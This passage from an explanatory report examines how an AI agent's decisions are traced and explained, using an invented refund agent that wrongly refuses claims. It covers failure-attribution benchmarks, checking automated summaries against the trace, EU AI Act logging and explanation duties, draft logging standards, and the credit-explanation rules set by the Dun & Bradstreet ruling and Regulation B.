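The invented refund case supports this. One investigator might blame step 4, where the agent refused without checking for a fault. Another might blame step 3, because the agent had just received the 45-day clause and did not act on it. A third might blame the instructions, which are not a step. The log has no entry for an omission, so any choice of step is partly a matter of convention.

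That is a good reason to collect several diagnoses, but it does not show that models are better at this than the earlier scores indicated, because a test that accepts more answers is easier to pass. The shop would still have to find out which of the suggested changes would have led to a different decision.

Researchers can avoid some of the argument over what caused a failure by causing it themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose developers took successful runs and inserted one error into each. They kept only the runs that then failed, so the inserted error is known to have made the difference. This left 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

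The files also contain information about where the errors are. *BLADE* removed it before testing, because results from a method that could read it would be worthless. *BLADE* also sensibly includes both inserted and natural errors, since inserted errors may stand out more and a method that finds them well may do worse on a real complaint.

### Checking an automated summary

When a trace is too long to read, an investigator will probably ask a model to summarise it. The summary is a post-hoc explanation, even though it is based on a record made at the time. Unlike most such explanations, it can cite entries in the trace for its claims, as the software built by Vineis and colleagues does, so that someone can check them.

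For the invented refusal, the check might look like this:

| Claim in the summary | Entry cited | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order was 34 days old | Step 2 | Read the entry | Correct |
| The policy allows refunds only within 30 days | Step 3 | Read the entry | Wrong, because it leaves out the 45-day clause |
| The agent looked for a fault report and found none | Step 3 | Search the whole trace for a query of the customer's notes | Wrong, because the agent never looked |
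| The agent refused because of the 30-day limit | Step 4 | Change the limit and replay the decision | Supported, because refusals fall from 94 in 100 to 8 |

Ordinary software can confirm that a cited entry exists and that any quotation from it is exact, but a person or a second model has to judge whether the entry supports the claim. To check a claim that something did not happen, investigators need to search the complete trace, since no single entry can prove it. To check a claim about a cause, they need a replay, because the entries show only the order of events.

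Checking a summary's citations will not reveal what the summary leaves out. A summary of the Tempe log could truthfully state that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, without mentioning that the software kept discarding her earlier positions. Investigators should therefore also read some of the entries that the summary does not cite, starting with those just before the failure.

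Another useful check is to run the same summariser on successful runs with the outcomes hidden. If it produces an equally convincing "cause of failure" for half of them, its account of the failed run deserves little trust.

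## Does the law require logs, explanations or both?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require companies to keep logs for some AI systems. A separate article of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

Both duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring people's credit, screening job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that performs a safety function in those products can also be high-risk. Neither annex covers refund claims, so the invented shop would have neither duty, but its case can still show what each duty would provide.

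### What the logs are for

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the article's three purposes:

- to detect situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- to help the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) monitor it after sale
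- to help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation

All three are about how the system behaves over time. Article 12 does not require a reason for any decision, let alone a record of rejected plans, which the Singapore Consensus companion report recommends that developers log. If the invented refund agent were high-risk, a log with the time of each request, the outcome, any errors and the model version might be enough to comply. The shop could see from that log that refusals had doubled since an update, but not that the agent had never read the day-12 note.

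Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input that led to a match, though it need not include faces that did not match.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If a person complains after seven months, the company may therefore have already deleted the log lawfully.

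### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

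The deployer has to provide an explanation even if it bought the system and knows little about how it works. According to agentliability-eu's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provider is responsible for supplying the necessary information in the instructions for use. The guide adds that the right to an explanation still applies if a human made the final decision using the system's output.

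Article 86 does not require the deployer to base its explanation on the logs. A lender could keep every log that Article 12 requires and still send a rejected applicant an explanation that someone wrote without reading the logs.

### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three logging articles. The regulation did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter and keeps the Act's general starting date.

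| Article | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider builds a system that can log events | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 19 | Provider keeps the logs | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer keeps the logs | Same dates |
| 86 | Deployer explains a decision on request | 2 August 2026, for Annex III only |

People have therefore formally had a right to an explanation since August 2026, more than a year before anyone has to keep the logs that could support it. The right may have no practical effect yet, because the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus, also exempts high-risk systems (including every one in use today) that are already on the market when Chapter III takes effect. The Act applies to companies that provide or use these systems only if the design changes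 significantly from that point.

A court might still enforce Article 86 sooner. The reasons given for the delay were mainly about missing standards and authorities, and a lender does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

The exemption will matter after 2027 too. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, the Omnibus lets it keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 might never need Article 12 logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is less clear how the exemption will work for agents, because a provider may replace the underlying model every few months, and someone will have to decide whether that is a significant design change.

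The Omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them, and retain any data and documents it considers necessary. Its inspectors can question staff and seal records. These powers cover most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can demand both records and explanations from these companies, whereas Article 86 entitles the affected person only to an explanation.

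### The two logging standards

Article 12 leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which companies don't have to follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each European standard written for the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, have it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the requirements it covers, which gives companies a strong incentive to follow it.

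Two standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical specification and prEN 18229-1 as the link to the AI Act.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Logging of events in AI systems generally | Logging by organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector |
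| Kinds of event | Errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias or declining performance, human interventions | Changes in inputs, performance, use of computing resources, accuracy, security, and data storage or quality |
| What determines the events to log | The risks of the system | The purposes in Article 12 and the hazards the provider identifies |

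ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard circulated in November 2025, comes closer to a decision trace than Article 12 does. Under the draft, a log can include inputs, outputs and decisions, and can draw on the system's use of stored data, but the company chooses whether to record these. The draft requires links between related events only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. "Decisions" means the choices or actions themselves, such as approving a transaction, and the draft's list of log contents does not mention options the system rejected.

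According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. For example, the invented shop might discover only after several complaints that it needed to record which customer notes its agent had read.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must describe how the system was functioning well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the person affected by a decision, and the refund agent could meet both conditions while refusing valid claims.

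However, the draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which helps in finding omissions. If the shop had specified that its agent should check for a fault before refusing a claim between 31 and 45 days old, the missing check would be an event, and the software could log it.

Both standards were unfinished in June 2026. Smith reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone to enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed both as under development in July.

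The international standard may have been published since then. An undated project page from Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication this year, but it lists the European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish the European version on 30 May 2027, so on that schedule it is still a draft in December 2026. After publication, the Commission would have about six months to review it before the first logging duties begin.

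CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, have tried to save time by allowing a draft to skip its final vote if the enquiry goes well. Any comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first could be published with gaps that reviewers have already pointed out.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often provides it. Its Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025.

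A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. Dun & Bradstreet objected that the information was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that it had broken the GDPR because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately justified its refusal. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city authority decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK challenged this decision in another Austrian court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

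The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's personal data to produce the credit profile. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It suggested that a company could tell the person how far changes in their personal data would have altered the result.

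Three answers to the customer in the invented refund case show the difference, supposing that the same right applied:

| Answer | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| The formula of a model that scores claims, with all its weights | No, because the customer could not work out what it meant for this claim |
| A complete log of several hundred events | No, because the customer would have to find the relevant ones and infer the rule |
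| "Your order was 34 days old and we had no fault on record. With a fault on record, the limit would have been 45 days." | Probably, if the system really did apply this rule |

The third answer would also let the customer reply that they had reported a fault on day 12.

The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful. A company cannot meet it with a plausible account written afterwards without checking what the system did. Checking requires some record of the decision, so in practice the right to an explanation gives the company a reason to keep logs even where no law requires them. With a language model, the company might also need to replay the decision to check what caused the refusal.

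The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. An expert for the authority could therefore examine the formula and the full log, and CK could receive a short explanation that the expert had checked against them.

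### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B expressly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

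The official commentary on Regulation B adds some detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

If similar rules applied to the invented refund, "age of order" and "no fault on record" would probably be enough, and the shop would not have to mention either time limit. The customer would learn that the shop had no record of their report, but would not get the explanation the Court of Justice requires of how the two reasons combined.

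Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can find the principal reasons in more than one way. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as happened with the SHAP scores for the refund, and both lists would be lawful. With a complex model, a lender may use SHAP itself to choose the reasons, in which case the instability of SHAP scores also affects the notice.

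In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if it did not describe the real one. The circulars are only guidance, but the statute and Regulation B themselves require specific reasons.

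For consumer credit, Regulation B also generally requires a lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That period is more than four times the AI Act's minimum, and the records include the information behind the individual decision, which an auditor would need most. But the rule applies only to credit and does not require a record of each step a model took.

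### How much may a log contain?

A full decision trace may contain everything a customer wrote, including details of their health or finances. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The Omnibus confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, so the six-month minimum does not allow a company to log everything and keep it indefinitely.

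The draft standards reflect this conflict. The ISO/IEC draft requires companies to explain and justify any limits that privacy places on their logging. VDE summarises its approach as storing logs long-term only when the law requires it. The CEN draft, however, requires longer retention where a system could cause irreversible harm, because the logs must last until the harm can be identified and attributed. If a job applicant discovers years later that a biased system rejected them, a log deleted after six months will not help. A provider that expects such delays has a good argument for longer storage, but should make it before collecting the data.

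The invented shop could justify keeping the times, software versions and identifiers of the records the agent read in its trace for longer than the full text of the conversation, because they reveal relatively little about a customer. It could delete the text once the deadline for complaints had passed, except in disputed cases. The GDPR allows a company to refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim.

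Deletion is harder if a hash chain protects the log, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The shop could store the customer's text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the chain would remain valid after the shop deleted the text. But a hash can still reveal short or predictable information. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the shop could add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text.

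Data protection law can also help a customer find out what a log contains. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a bank's customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice ruled that he was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted it, but not normally the employees' names. The case concerned human staff, but an agent's lookups presumably count as consultations too. If the invented shop answered a similar request in enough detail, its customer could see that the agent had opened the order record but not the fault note.
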